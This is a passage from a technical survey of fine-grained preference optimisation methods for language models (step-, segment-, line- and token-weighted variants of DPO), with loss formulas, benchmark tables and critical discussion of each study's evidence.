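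Making the weights in each solution add up to 1 may matter as much. Standard DPO gives every step a weight of 1. Xu and colleagues describe their method as equivalent to standard DPO when $\gamma$ approaches zero, but each of $K$ steps then has a weight of $1/K$. This makes the updates smaller and stops long solutions from getting more total weight than short ones.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on MATH, followed by GSM8K.

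| Supervised model | Before | Standard DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2, 77.7 | 24.8, 70.7 | 28.9, 79.6 | 30.5, 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6, 78.5 | 23.4, 62.3 | 31.8, 80.1 | 35.0, 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7, 86.4 | 51.7, 87.3 | 52.9, 86.6 | 53.2, 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9, 88.3 | 20.0, 27.3 | 54.9, 88.4 | 55.4, 89.3 |

Standard DPO is a poor baseline here. The fall from 88.3% to 27.3% looks more like unstable training than the effect of a few misjudged steps, and Lee and colleagues used standard DPO to improve an 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics.

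The comparison with Step-DPO is more informative. Full-Step-DPO scored higher in all eight cases, by 0.3 to 3.2 points, with smaller gaps on the two stronger models. On two sets of harder problems from outside the training data, it improved seven of eight results, while Step-DPO improved two. We can't attribute these gains to the step weights alone, because the pairs also differed. Full-Step-DPO used up to 16 pairs of newly sampled solutions per problem, while Step-DPO used the pairs its developers had published.

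### Restarting a dialogue at the faulty turn

In a dialogue, the model writes only half of the text, so it is harder to tell what caused a bad result. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) train agents for SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations, such as negotiations, in which two agents each pursue a private goal. GPT-4o rates how far an agent reached its goal, from 0 to 10, and how the relationship fared, from −5 to 5.

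Earlier methods, such as ETO, compare a whole good dialogue with a whole bad one, which penalises the harmless turns in the bad dialogue. A dialogue restarted from the beginning may also go better only because the other speaker happened to be more accommodating, in which case the agent's turns contain little worth learning.

Segment-level DPO (SDPO) starts from a dialogue in which the agent scored below 7 for its goal. GPT-4o picks the turn that mattered most and could have been better. The agent then plays the dialogue five more times from just before that turn, and the best of these becomes the preferred sample if it beats the original. GPT-4o then selects the segment of the better dialogue that earned the higher score, and SDPO pairs it with an equally long segment of the original. Only the agent's own turns in these segments enter the loss. The procedure produced 1,019 pairs, and in 89%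 of them the segments were three turns long.

The equal length has a mathematical motive. In ordinary DPO, the normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. In a dialogue, the two versions of a later turn follow different histories, so this argument fails. Ma and colleagues define the reward in such a way that $Z$ is the same constant for every turn. If the segments have $T_w$ and $T_l$ turns, the difference in reward then contains the term

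$$\beta\,(T_w-T_l)\log Z,$$

which vanishes when the lengths are equal. The rest of the derivation is looser. In their definition, the reward of each turn also depends on the probabilities of the agent's earlier replies, so adding up the turns should count early replies several times, but the printed loss counts each reply once.

The table shows average goal scores for a Llama-3.1-8B agent that plays against a copy of itself. The supervised model scored 7.81.

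| Turns in rejected segment | Turns in preferred segment | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (standard DPO) | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| Same as preferred | Chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 |
| All from the faulty turn on | All from the faulty turn on | 8.19 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | Training collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Training collapsed |

When the segments differed in length, training collapsed only if the rejected one was longer. Ma and colleagues take these failures as support for their theory, but the constant $Z$ alone does not explain why it should matter which segment is longer. When the rejected segment is longer, the loss lowers the probability of more text than it raises, which might be enough to ruin the model.

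SDPO's lead over standard DPO shrinks from 0.61 points in self-play to 0.33 when the partner is GPT-4o (8.13 against 7.80), and its lead over ETO with that partner is only 0.11. Each figure comes from a single test run. GPT-4o also chose the faulty turns and the segments and graded the results, so the trained agent may partly have learned GPT-4o's preferences. Three of the researchers checked 40 of its choices by hand and, on average, judged the choice of faulty turn correct in about 27 cases, ambiguous in 11 and wrong in 2.

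Training on higher-scoring preferred samples sometimes produced a worse agent. Dialogues played from the beginning scored higher than those restarted at the faulty turn, but the methods that trained on them did worse. Preferred samples from GPT-4-turbo also scored higher than the agent's own, but training on them gave a self-play goal score of 8.11, compared with 8.42 when training on the agent's own samples. Gu and colleagues found a similar result for factual prose when another model wrote the answers.

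### Comparing candidates for the same line

An answer with many components can contain a separate comparison for each. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization*, apply this idea, which they call SSPO, to dubbing. A dubbed line should take as long to speak as the original, but a translation from Chinese into English usually takes longer. Their penalty for a line is

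$$P=e^{\max(0,\,d_t-d_s)}+\max(0,\,d_s-d_t)-1,$$

where $d_s$ and $d_t$ are the durations of the original and the translation in seconds. A translation that is one second too long has a penalty of 1.72, and one that is a second too short has a penalty of 1.

The model translates 35 lines in one answer. For the first line it writes 20 candidates, and two translation-scoring models remove the worst fifth. Of the rest, the candidate with the lowest penalty becomes preferred and the one with the highest becomes rejected. The preferred translation then joins the context, and the model writes 20 candidates for the second line. Both versions of every line thus follow the same text. With $p_i$ for the text before line $i$, and $t_i^w$ and $t_i^l$ for its preferred and rejected translations, the loss is

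$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(t_i^w\mid p_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t_i^w\mid p_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(t_i^l\mid p_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t_i^l\mid p_i)}\right).$$

The method skips lines such as "Good morning", whose candidates hardly vary.

The researchers compared SSPO with two forms of standard DPO. In one, they sampled whole answers and ranked them by total penalty. In the other, they built one answer from the best candidate for each line and another from the worst. The table shows average penalties, so lower is better.

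| Training | GLM-4-9B, English | Qwen2.5-14B, English | GLM-4-9B, Thai | Qwen2.5-14B, Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.428 | 0.423 | 0.360 | 0.362 |
| Standard DPO, whole samples | 0.432 | 0.408 | 0.358 | 0.369 |
| Standard DPO, built line by line | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.360 | 0.373 |
| SSPO | 0.283 | 0.272 | 0.254 | 0.198 |

Standard DPO achieved almost nothing, even with answers built line by line. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the different contexts in which it compares lines. In two whole answers, line 20 follows 19 good translations in one and 19 bad ones in the other.

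The form of the loss probably also contributes. Standard DPO has one sigmoid factor for the whole answer, while SSPO has one for each line. Suppose training has given each of the 35 lines a margin of 0.1. The whole answer then has a margin of 3.5, and its factor is $\sigma(-3.5)\approx 0.03$. The factor for a single line is still $\sigma(-0.1)\approx 0.48$, so SSPO pushes about 16 times as strongly. SSPO also had about 10,000 comparisons, whereas the roughly 600 prompts in the training set presumably gave standard DPO only about 600.

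In one example, a Chinese line lasts 1.52 seconds. The supervised model translated it as "Do you still remember what the Spirit King told you?", which takes 2.37 seconds. After SSPO, the model translated it as "Do you remember what the Spirit King said?", which takes 1.97 seconds. Such cuts reduced quality only slightly overall. Professional translators who compared the two Qwen models' English subtitles preferred SSPO's in 24% of cases and the supervised model's in 26%.

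A successor, adaptive local preference optimisation (ALPO), uses the same sampling scheme to make subtitles more vivid. In *From Utterance to Vividity* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 15 candidate translations of each line. ALPO still skips lines whose candidates vary little, and it gives the others more weight the more their candidates vary. It also sets $\beta$ for each line in proportion to the gap between the scores of the two paired translations.

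ALPO also changes the context used in training. In SSPO, every training line follows the best available translations of the lines before it, but when the finished model translates a real film, it has to continue from its own ordinary translations. ALPO therefore often puts a randomly chosen candidate into the context instead of a preferred one.

For English to Chinese, ALPO raised the vividness score from 59.2 to 76.6 out of 100. Without the line weights and the skipping rule, the score was 67.4. Always using preferred translations as context gave 73.4, and a fixed $\beta$ gave 74.7. Three other language models did the grading, which makes it less likely that the trained model had only learned the Qwen scorer's preferences. Human evaluators found ALPO's translations more vivid than the supervised model's in 38% of comparisons and less vivid in 21%.

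### Revising a poor answer

All these methods depend on the model writing a better answer itself. Another way to get a closely matched pair is to have a stronger model correct the faulty answer. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, call this contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR). Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a prompt, and GPT-4-turbo improves the answer with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the preferred sample and the original the rejected one.

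In one example, a table lists five restaurants, three of them in Paris, but Llama's answer at one point gives the number in Paris as two. The revision corrects the number and keeps the outline, but it also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, which is unrelated to the error. The instructions to GPT-4-turbo asked for clarity and engagement as well as correctness, so the pairs differ in more than the errors. On average, a revision and its original shared 43% of their distinct tokens, only slightly more than the 39% for two separate samples from Llama.

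The researchers built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama on each. The table gives the change in its score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, for the best of 18 checkpoints. APO-zero and APO-down are two alternatives to the DPO loss.

| Preferred sample | Rejected sample | Standard DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision | Llama's answer | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
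| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |
| Better of two Llama answers | Worse of the two | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Better of two answers by other models | Worse of the two | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for revising. In both, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred sample and Llama the rejected one, yet the revisions gave better results with all three losses. A fresh answer by GPT-4-turbo differs from Llama's in many ways unrelated to quality, and training can widen the margin through any of them.

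With standard DPO, however, training on the revisions worked much worse than training on pairs of Llama's own answers. Likelihood displacement may explain this. A revision repeats much of the original after each correction, and Yuan and colleagues found that identical text after a difference tends to lose probability. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that standard DPO first raised the probability of the preferred answers in held-out pairs and later lowered it.

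These figures are somewhat too high for every method, because the researchers used the test itself to pick the best checkpoint. They are also unstable. On a second version of MixEval-Hard, from two months later, standard DPO gained 5.05 points from the revisions and APO-zero gained 5.95. On AlpacaEval 2, the best result came from pairs of Llama's own answers.

### Deciding whether the preferred answer should become more probable

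A revised answer from a stronger model is probably better than what Llama would write by itself, so it makes sense to train Llama to make that answer more probable. Doing the same with the better of two poor answers may not help. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model that usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, trained on a pair in which the preferred answer is worth 8 and the rejected one 6. Making the preferred answer more probable could make the model worse, even though the ranking is correct.

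Anchored preference optimisation (APO) therefore fixes the direction in which each probability should move. Its two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_l)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)\big)-\sigma(m).$$

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the preferred sample and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. It suits pairs whose preferred sample is better than the model's usual answers. When the preferred sample is worse than those answers, APO-down is more suitable because it lowers the likelihood of both samples, and of the rejected one further. At the start of training, the two terms of its loss cancel for the preferred sample, so only the rejected one moves. As the margin between the samples grows, the term that raises the preferred sample weakens, and that sample's likelihood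 begins to fall too.

The results in the table mostly follow this logic. APO-down did best on the answers by other models, about 80% of which came from models weaker than Llama, and it hurt performance on the revisions. Neither variant worked on GPT-4-turbo's unrevised answers, where supervised fine-tuning on the preferred samples was best, with a gain of 2.45 points.

"Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions" makes a single choice for a whole dataset about whether training should raise or lower the probability of the preferred answers, and suggests making that choice for each pair as a next step. Choosing for each pair would still treat an answer as a single unit. If a biography with three true sentences out of four is better than what the model usually writes, APO-zero raises the probability of the false sentence too. Correcting the false sentence before training removes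 this problem.

### Finding a prompt that the answer does satisfy

Some answers are wrong only in relation to their prompt. Suppose a user asks for two bullet points and the model writes three good ones. A corrected answer with two points is better, but training on that pair also makes the model less likely to use a style of answer that would suit another request. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second pair that prefers the faulty answer to the correction. For this pair, a teacher model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a new prompt that the faulty answer satisfies.

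The two pairs contain the same texts, so training updates that favour one text regardless of the prompt tend to cancel. Training can then reduce the loss on both pairs only by making the model's choice between the texts depend on what the user asked for.

Rewriting the prompt to fit the answer works only when the error is a failure to follow instructions. The researchers exclude answers with factual, mathematical or logical errors, because a new prompt doesn't correct them. For example, "Marie Curie discovered uranium" would fit only a prompt that asked for a false statement.

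The strict selection leaves few reversed pairs. From 2,000 prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced 2,428 answers that met at least half, but not all, of the constraints. To correct an answer, the model rewrote it using a hint from the teacher. This produced 1,443 ordinary pairs, and 282 reversed pairs passed all the checks.

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained models on 146 held-out cases. After DPO on the ordinary pairs alone, the model ranked the two answers correctly 99.3% of the time under the original prompt but only 6.8% under the new prompt. It had learned to disfavour the faulty answer almost regardless of the request. Adding the reversed pairs raised accuracy under the new prompt to 62.3% without lowering it under the original. That accuracy reached only 32.9% with prompts made by mechanically changing the violated constraints.

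The effect on newly written answers is smaller. The table gives average scores in per cent on IFEval and on the third turn of Multi-IF, which tests instruction following over several turns in eight languages.

| Training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary pairs | 87.4 | 66.1 |
| With reversed pairs, prompts shuffled | 88.3 | 68.3 |
| With reversed pairs, prompts matched | 90.3 | 70.5 |

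In the third row, each reversed pair has a prompt that belongs to a different pair. Training with these mismatched pairs still undid about two thirds of the damage on Multi-IF, so part of the benefit does not depend on matching the answer to its prompt. The size of the gain on IFEval is uncertain. Over three training runs, ordinary pairs averaged 87.8 and the full method 88.8, a difference of 1.0 instead of 2.9. When reversed pairs numbered 30% of the ordinary pairs instead of about 20%, the score on IFBench, another test of following instructions, fell below that of training without them.

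### Sampling, revising and locating errors

The methods differ in where the better version comes from and in what has to judge the fault.

| Method | Source of the better version | What judges or finds the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | A right continuation from the faulty step | A person or GPT-4 |
| Full-Step-DPO | 32 whole solutions per problem | A scorer trained on final answers |
| SDPO | Five new dialogues from the faulty turn | GPT-4o |
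| SSPO | 20 candidates for every line | A measure that applies to single lines |
| CLAIR | A revision by a stronger model | The model that revises |
| Bidirectional Preference Synthesis | The model's own rewrite after a hint | Constraint checks and a teacher model |

Sampling from the fault onwards needs fewer attempts than sampling whole answers. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes ten steps correctly 11% of the time, but if the fault is in step 6, five steps remain and a new continuation succeeds about 33% of the time. However, a step that the model got wrong is probably harder than average. If the model gets that step right only 5% of the time, five attempts produce at least one correct version 23% of the time, and 20 attempts do so 64% of the time. Sampling for every component can take longer than training. SSPO writes 700 candidates for a prompt with 35 lines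 and has to take the lines in order, so sampling took about three hours on eight graphics processors, while training took one and a half.

A stronger reviser can supply a correct version that the model being trained would never write, so it is the better choice for the hardest prompts. But the model may learn to imitate another model's habits, as may have happened with the unrevised GPT-4-turbo answers. Letting the model rewrite its own answer after a hint reduces this risk, but only if the hint is enough for it to produce a correct answer.

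Step-DPO and SDPO depend most on locating the error correctly. Suppose GPT-4 blames step 3 of Anna's solution instead of step 2. New continuations then start from the incorrect change of 7 euros and almost never reach the right answer, so usually no pair results and the mistake is easy to notice. If GPT-4 blames step 1, the mistake is harder to notice because most new solutions from the start will be correct and will produce a pair. Training on that pair teaches the model to prefer one correct version of step 1 to another.

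These methods need fewer components to be labelled than a mask does, but they have to generate new text. For a chain of reasoning, finding the first wrong step is enough, and the later steps are hard to label anyway because they build on a false result. But a biography may contain several unrelated errors. A mask can use all of them in one pair, while a method that corrects only the first would need a new pair for each. For programs, two existing samples may be enough to locate the fault. If a correct and an incorrect version share a beginning and an end, the difference that matters is in the part in between. Focused-DPO is based on this idea.

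## Choosing tokens when no checker judges each part

A program passes or fails a set of tests as a whole, and most preference data record only which of two answers is better. Developers can still give some tokens more weight than others by comparing the text of the two answers, estimating each token's value with language models, or using what they know about the task's format.

### Comparing the text of two programs

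Suppose a prompt asks for the even numbers in a list, and a model writes this correct function:

```
def evens(xs):
  out = []
  for x in xs:
    if x % 2 == 0:
      out.append(x)
  return out
```

In a second attempt, the model writes `1` instead of `0`, so the function returns the odd numbers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focused-DPO*, find the beginning and the ending that two such programs share. The part left in the middle, here a single digit, gets extra weight:

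$$m=\beta\big[\,2\rho(\text{mid}_w)-2\rho(\text{mid}_l)+\rho(\text{end}_w)\,\big].$$

The shared beginning cancels because its log-ratio is the same in both programs. The shared ending does not cancel fully because it follows different text in each program, and Yuan and colleagues found that such endings tend to lose probability. Focused-DPO avoids this by leaving out the rejected program's ending.

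For each prompt, the model writes ten programs and a set of tests to check them. A program scores higher if it passes high-scoring tests, and a test scores higher if high-scoring programs pass it. After several rounds, the tests that the top-scoring program passes are used to determine which programs count as correct. If most of the ten programs misunderstand the task in the same way, this procedure can label them correct.

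To check that the middle matters, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct the beginning of a program and one of the two middles, and had it write the rest. It produced a correct program 90% of the time after the right middle and 3% of the time after the wrong one. But the researchers had picked pairs with a large gap in score and long shared text, so the results may be less clear-cut for programs in general.

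The table gives the same model's accuracy in per cent on two benchmarks of short Python tasks.

| Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 71.4 |
| Standard DPO | 85.4 | 74.3 |
| Focused-DPO, weight of 1 on the middle | 87.2 | 74.9 |
| Focused-DPO, with the rejected ending included | 86.6 | 74.9 |
| Focused-DPO | 87.8 | 76.2 |
| Focused-DPO, weight of 5 on the middle | 76.8 | 68.8 |

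Focused-DPO solved four more of the 164 HumanEval+ tasks than standard DPO. Leaving out the rejected ending, with no extra weight on the middle, accounts for three of those four. A weight of 5 on the middle made the model worse than before training. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, Focused-DPO beat standard DPO with all five models tested, by 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points.

### Security flaws

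Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, use a similar comparison of texts to teach models to write secure code. They had GPT-4o write about 10,000 pairs of Python programs, each made up of an insecure program and a version that fixes its weakness with as few changes as possible. Their method, localised preference optimisation (LPO), treats every token that differs between the two programs as relevant to security. On average, this selects 26% of the tokens in the secure program and 16% in the insecure one.

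LPO builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. With $D_w$ and $D_l$ for the differing tokens of the secure and insecure programs, and $|y|$ for a program's length, the loss is

$$\Delta=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_{t\in D_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_{t\in D_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}),$$

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma)-\alpha\sum_{t\notin D_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}).$$

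Here $\gamma$ is the target margin. The last term is a supervised loss on the rest of the secure program, which keeps the model writing working code.

The mask keeps whatever differs between the programs, on the assumption that the differences concern security. In one pair that Hasan and colleagues print, the insecure program downloads a web page with certificate checks turned off. The secure version turns them on, but it also adds lines that catch a failed request and print a message. The mask keeps those lines too, although they are unrelated to the weakness.

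The table shows results for StarCoder2-7B. The middle column gives the percentage of programs in which automatic analysers found at least one security problem, and the last gives accuracy on HumanEval-X, a test of general coding.

| Training | Insecure programs | General coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, on the secure programs | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| Standard DPO | 31.8 | 38.4 |
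| SimPO | 32.0 | 38.3 |
| LPO without the supervised term | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| LPO | 11.4 | 38.9 |

Standard DPO did not improve on supervised training, whereas LPO cut the share of insecure programs by almost two thirds. This is one of the largest effects attributed to a mask in this field. Part of it may reflect the choice of graders, because CodeQL and Bandit, the two analysers that graded the programs, also guided GPT-4o when it revised the training programs. The loss in general coding ability also varies. With Mistral-7B, LPO halved the share of insecure programs compared with supervised training, but accuracy on HumanEval-X fell from 37.1% to 28.7%.

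These data also include faulty preferred answers. The analysers found problems in 37.4% of GPT-4o's first "secure" programs and in 12.7% after one round of revision. Removing the pairs that were still faulty made almost no difference. The trained model wrote insecure programs 11.7% of the time without those pairs and 11.4% with them, compared with 30.7% when it was trained on the unrevised programs. The mask may explain why the smaller share of faults did little harm. A flaw that both programs share lies outside the differing tokens, so the preference part of the loss excludes it, although the supervised term makes the flaw slightly more likely.

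### Estimating the reward of each token

Text comparison works poorly on two conversational answers that share few phrases. In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each token's value with a pair of language models. They observe that even preferred answers contain low-reward tokens. In an ideal dataset, they argue, all tokens in the preferred answers would have the same expected reward, so treating them equally would be right. They use importance sampling to reweight the tokens in real data to imitate this ideal dataset.

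One of the two models, $\pi^+$, leans towards good answers and the other, $\pi^-$, towards bad ones. The weight of a token is

$$w_t=\exp\!\Big(\pm\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\,-0.5,\,1.5\Big)\Big),$$

with a plus sign in preferred answers and a minus sign in rejected ones. The clip function limits the logarithm to the range from −0.5 to 1.5. If $\pi^+$ gives a token a probability of 0.3 and $\pi^-$ gives it 0.1, the token's weight is 3 in a preferred answer and one third in a rejected one. The weights multiply the log-ratios in the DPO margin. The loss also has a correction term, which made little difference in the experiments.

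Liu and colleagues tried three ways of making the two models. The simplest was to give one model two instructions, such as to be a harmless or a harmful assistant. The second was to fine-tune one copy on the preferred answers and another on the rejected ones. The third was to train one copy with DPO on the pairs and another with DPO on the same pairs reversed. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified as safe after LLaMA2-7B was trained on each of two preference datasets.

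| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 |
| TIS-DPO, two instructions | 75.9 | 55.9 |
| TIS-DPO, two fine-tuned models | 89.6 | 81.4 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO and reversed DPO | 96.7 | 92.6 |

The best version gained 22 points on the first dataset and 36 on the second, and scores for helpfulness did not fall. The method scored 74.9% on PKU-SafeRLHF with all weights set to 1, about the same as DPO, but only 21% with random weights. The random control may have been unusually harsh, because the researchers drew its weights from the range −0.5 to 1.5. About a quarter would have been negative and pushed tokens the wrong way.

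Setting all weights to 1 does not isolate the effect of choosing tokens either. The formula allows weights from 0.61 to 4.48 in preferred answers but only 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones, so TIS-DPO may push preferred answers up more strongly overall, much as an added supervised term would. In a separate experiment on summaries, the weighted log-ratio of the preferred answers rose during training, while under standard DPO it fell. A control that gives each side one constant weight, equal to that side's average, would show how much the choice of tokens adds.

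### Sparing rejected tokens that resemble the preferred answer

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, change only the weights of rejected tokens. They ask how much lowering a token's probability would also lower the preferred answer's. Yuan and colleagues' formula for likelihood displacement contains the inner product of the two answers' gradients, which is a sum over the rejected tokens:

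$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle=\sum_t\langle g_w,g_{l,t}\rangle.$$

A rejected token with a large positive term does the most harm to the preferred answer. GAW-PO computes a version of this term for every rejected token before training, with the preferred tokens rescaled so that a few surprising ones do not dominate. It also compares each token with the average gradient of all preferred answers in the dataset. The larger of the two results is the token's score $s_t$, and its weight is

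$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right).$$

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so all weights fall between 0.27 and 0.73. The method therefore weakens the penalty on every rejected token, and does so most where the token's gradient aligns with the preferred answer's.

In one example the researchers print, the prompt asks for a data array with no other text, and the marker that opens a code block gets a high weight because it breaks that rule. The same marker gets a low weight in another answer, whose prompt has no such rule. Computing the weights for 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for one training run.

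Training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 supervised model with GAW-PO gave an average score of 41.99 on eleven benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, reasoning and coding. Standard DPO gave 41.02 and TIS-DPO 41.34, so TIS-DPO's large safety gains did not carry over to these tasks. The 0.97-point difference between GAW-PO and DPO is hard to interpret because GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high. When both used the higher rate, they behaved similarly at the larger values of β.

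The methods differ much more at small values of β, which let the model move further from the reference model. With β = 0.002, the model trained with standard DPO lost almost all its ability, while GAW-PO achieved its best average, 47.82. Dutulescu and colleagues then replaced GAW-PO's weights with two controls.

| Weights on rejected tokens, β = 0.002 | Average of eleven benchmarks | HumanEval+ |
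|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

Halving the penalty on every token, with no selection, was enough to prevent the collapse. Choosing the tokens added another 2.1 points. More than half of that came from the coding benchmark HumanEval+, and the mathematics scores hardly changed. Rejected programs often contain much correct code, which may be why selection helped most on that benchmark.

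### Records in which a few tokens decide

*TAB-PO* uses DPO to train models that turn text into structured records, such as lists of the scientific terms in a paper and the relations between them. The preferred sample is the record human annotators wrote. The rejected sample is a copy with a small, realistic change, such as a wrong label, a missing entry or a wrong link. Many of these changes imitate mistakes the supervised model made on other examples.

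In such a pair, most tokens are brackets, quotation marks and field names. Only about 13% of the tokens in the scientific records, and 20% in a second dataset of messages between patients and clinics, determine whether the record is correct. After the first token where the two answers differ, the gradients of even identical brackets may not cancel and can make up much of the update. The developers call this gradient dilution. They also describe preferred-token erosion, which is likelihood displacement at a single token, such as the correct label.

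TAB-PO keeps the standard DPO loss and adds a supervised term for preferred tokens that the model finds unlikely:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\frac{\lambda}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U}-\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}),$$

where $U$ contains the preferred tokens with a probability below $\tau=0.87$, $|U|$ is their number, and $\lambda=0.5$. Nothing in this formula refers to labels or links. It reaches them because they are the tokens the model is least sure of, while it predicts most brackets with near certainty.

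Relations between terms are among the hardest parts of the scientific records. Across six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, TAB-PO raised F1 (a score combining precision and completeness) on these relations by an average of 7.9 points over the supervised models. Standard DPO raised it by 0.6 points.

The ablations, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, only partly support the added term. Reducing its strength to $\lambda=0.1$ lowered the average score on each dataset by about one point. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ to 0.25 reduced the F1 score for detailed labels in the patient messages from 78.1 to 48.6. That is odd, because a lower threshold should bring the method closer to standard DPO, which scored 70.7. One possible reason is that the term averages over the selected tokens, so each gets a very strong push when there are very few.

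No ablation removes the DPO loss and keeps the supervised term. Since the preferred records are correct, much of the gain could come from further supervised training on difficult tokens. With partly correct answers from a weak model, the term would also select any false name to which the model gave a low probability.

### Masking frequent tokens

A mask can also improve DPO without any information about which answer is right. Saini and colleagues count the tokens in 4,000 training pairs, ignoring which answer in each pair is preferred. They then exclude from the loss every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the total. For Llama 3 this removes about 50 types, which account for roughly a third of the text.

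Compared with standard DPO, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With the Llama model, it also beat SparsePO (51.4%), which learns a mask during training, and SePO (50.7%), which uses a model trained with DPO to select 30% of the tokens.

The mask cannot detect errors, since it treats a comma the same way in a true sentence as in a false one. It can even hide an error, because the frequent tokens that Saini and colleagues list for three model families include several single digits, and the only difference in the `evens` example is one digit.

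The gain may come from dropping tokens that carry little information about quality. When the researchers deleted the frequent tokens from answers, a separate reward model's rankings agreed with human choices 61.4% of the time. Agreement was 56.7% when they deleted the same number of random tokens, and 51.7%, close to guessing, when they kept only the frequent tokens.

However, the result depends heavily on the threshold. Masking about 25 types gave a win rate of 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both below standard DPO. Masking 50 random types gave 50.2%, but random types are mostly rare, so that mask removed far fewer tokens. Saini and colleagues did compare frequent types with random types that cover as many tokens, but only by counting, without training a model.

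### Distinctive tokens and correct tokens

None of these methods can determine whether part of a preferred answer is wrong. The table shows the weights they can assign to tokens; standard DPO gives every token a weight of 1.

| Method | Tokens of the preferred answer | Tokens of the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Focused-DPO | 2 in the middle, 1 in the ending | 2 in the middle, 0 in the ending |
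| LPO | 1 where the texts differ, otherwise only the supervised term | 1 where the texts differ, otherwise 0 |
| TIS-DPO | 0.61 to 4.48 | 0.22 to 1.65 |
| GAW-PO | 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| TAB-PO | 1, plus a supervised term if unlikely | 1 |
| Frequency mask | 0 if frequent, otherwise 1 | 0 if frequent, otherwise 1 |

Focused-DPO, LPO and TAB-PO mostly avoid the problem of errors in preferred answers because their preferred samples have passed tests or come from a stronger model or annotators. In the Curie pair, where the preferred answer says she discovered uranium and the rejected one says polonium, a text comparison would select only those two words. Training would then make "uranium" more likely and "polonium" less likely, at full strength.

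TIS-DPO could in principle give "uranium" a low weight, but even its lowest weight for a preferred token, 0.61, pushes the word's probability up. The estimated weight may also be wrong. In the best version, $\pi^+$ has already trained with DPO on the same pair. That training pushed the probability of "uranium" up, so the word may look like a high-reward token for that reason alone. An error more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones would appear to have an even higher reward.

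GAW-PO makes a false sentence more likely when both answers contain it after the same text. In standard DPO, the preferred answer pushes the sentence's probability up and the rejected answer pushes it down by the same amount, so the two cancel. GAW-PO leaves the upward push at full strength but reduces the downward push, because the sentence's gradient is the same in both answers. At a weight of 0.3, the downward push cancels only 30% of the upward push, and 70% remains.

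An improvement over standard DPO is therefore weak evidence that a method has located errors. The improvement may instead come from reducing the total penalty on rejected answers, as the constant weight of 0.489 did, or from removing uninformative tokens, as the frequency mask may have done. A fair control would keep the same number of tokens in the loss, and the same total weight on the preferred and rejected answers, but choose the tokens at random. It would also be useful for masks that rely on a checker.

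Developers could also test the weights directly on answers whose parts already have labels, such as circuits whose signals a simulator has checked, and count how often the wrong parts of preferred answers receive less weight than the right ones. Liu et al. and Dutulescu et al. give only a handful of examples of sensible weights.

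## Where restricting the loss fails

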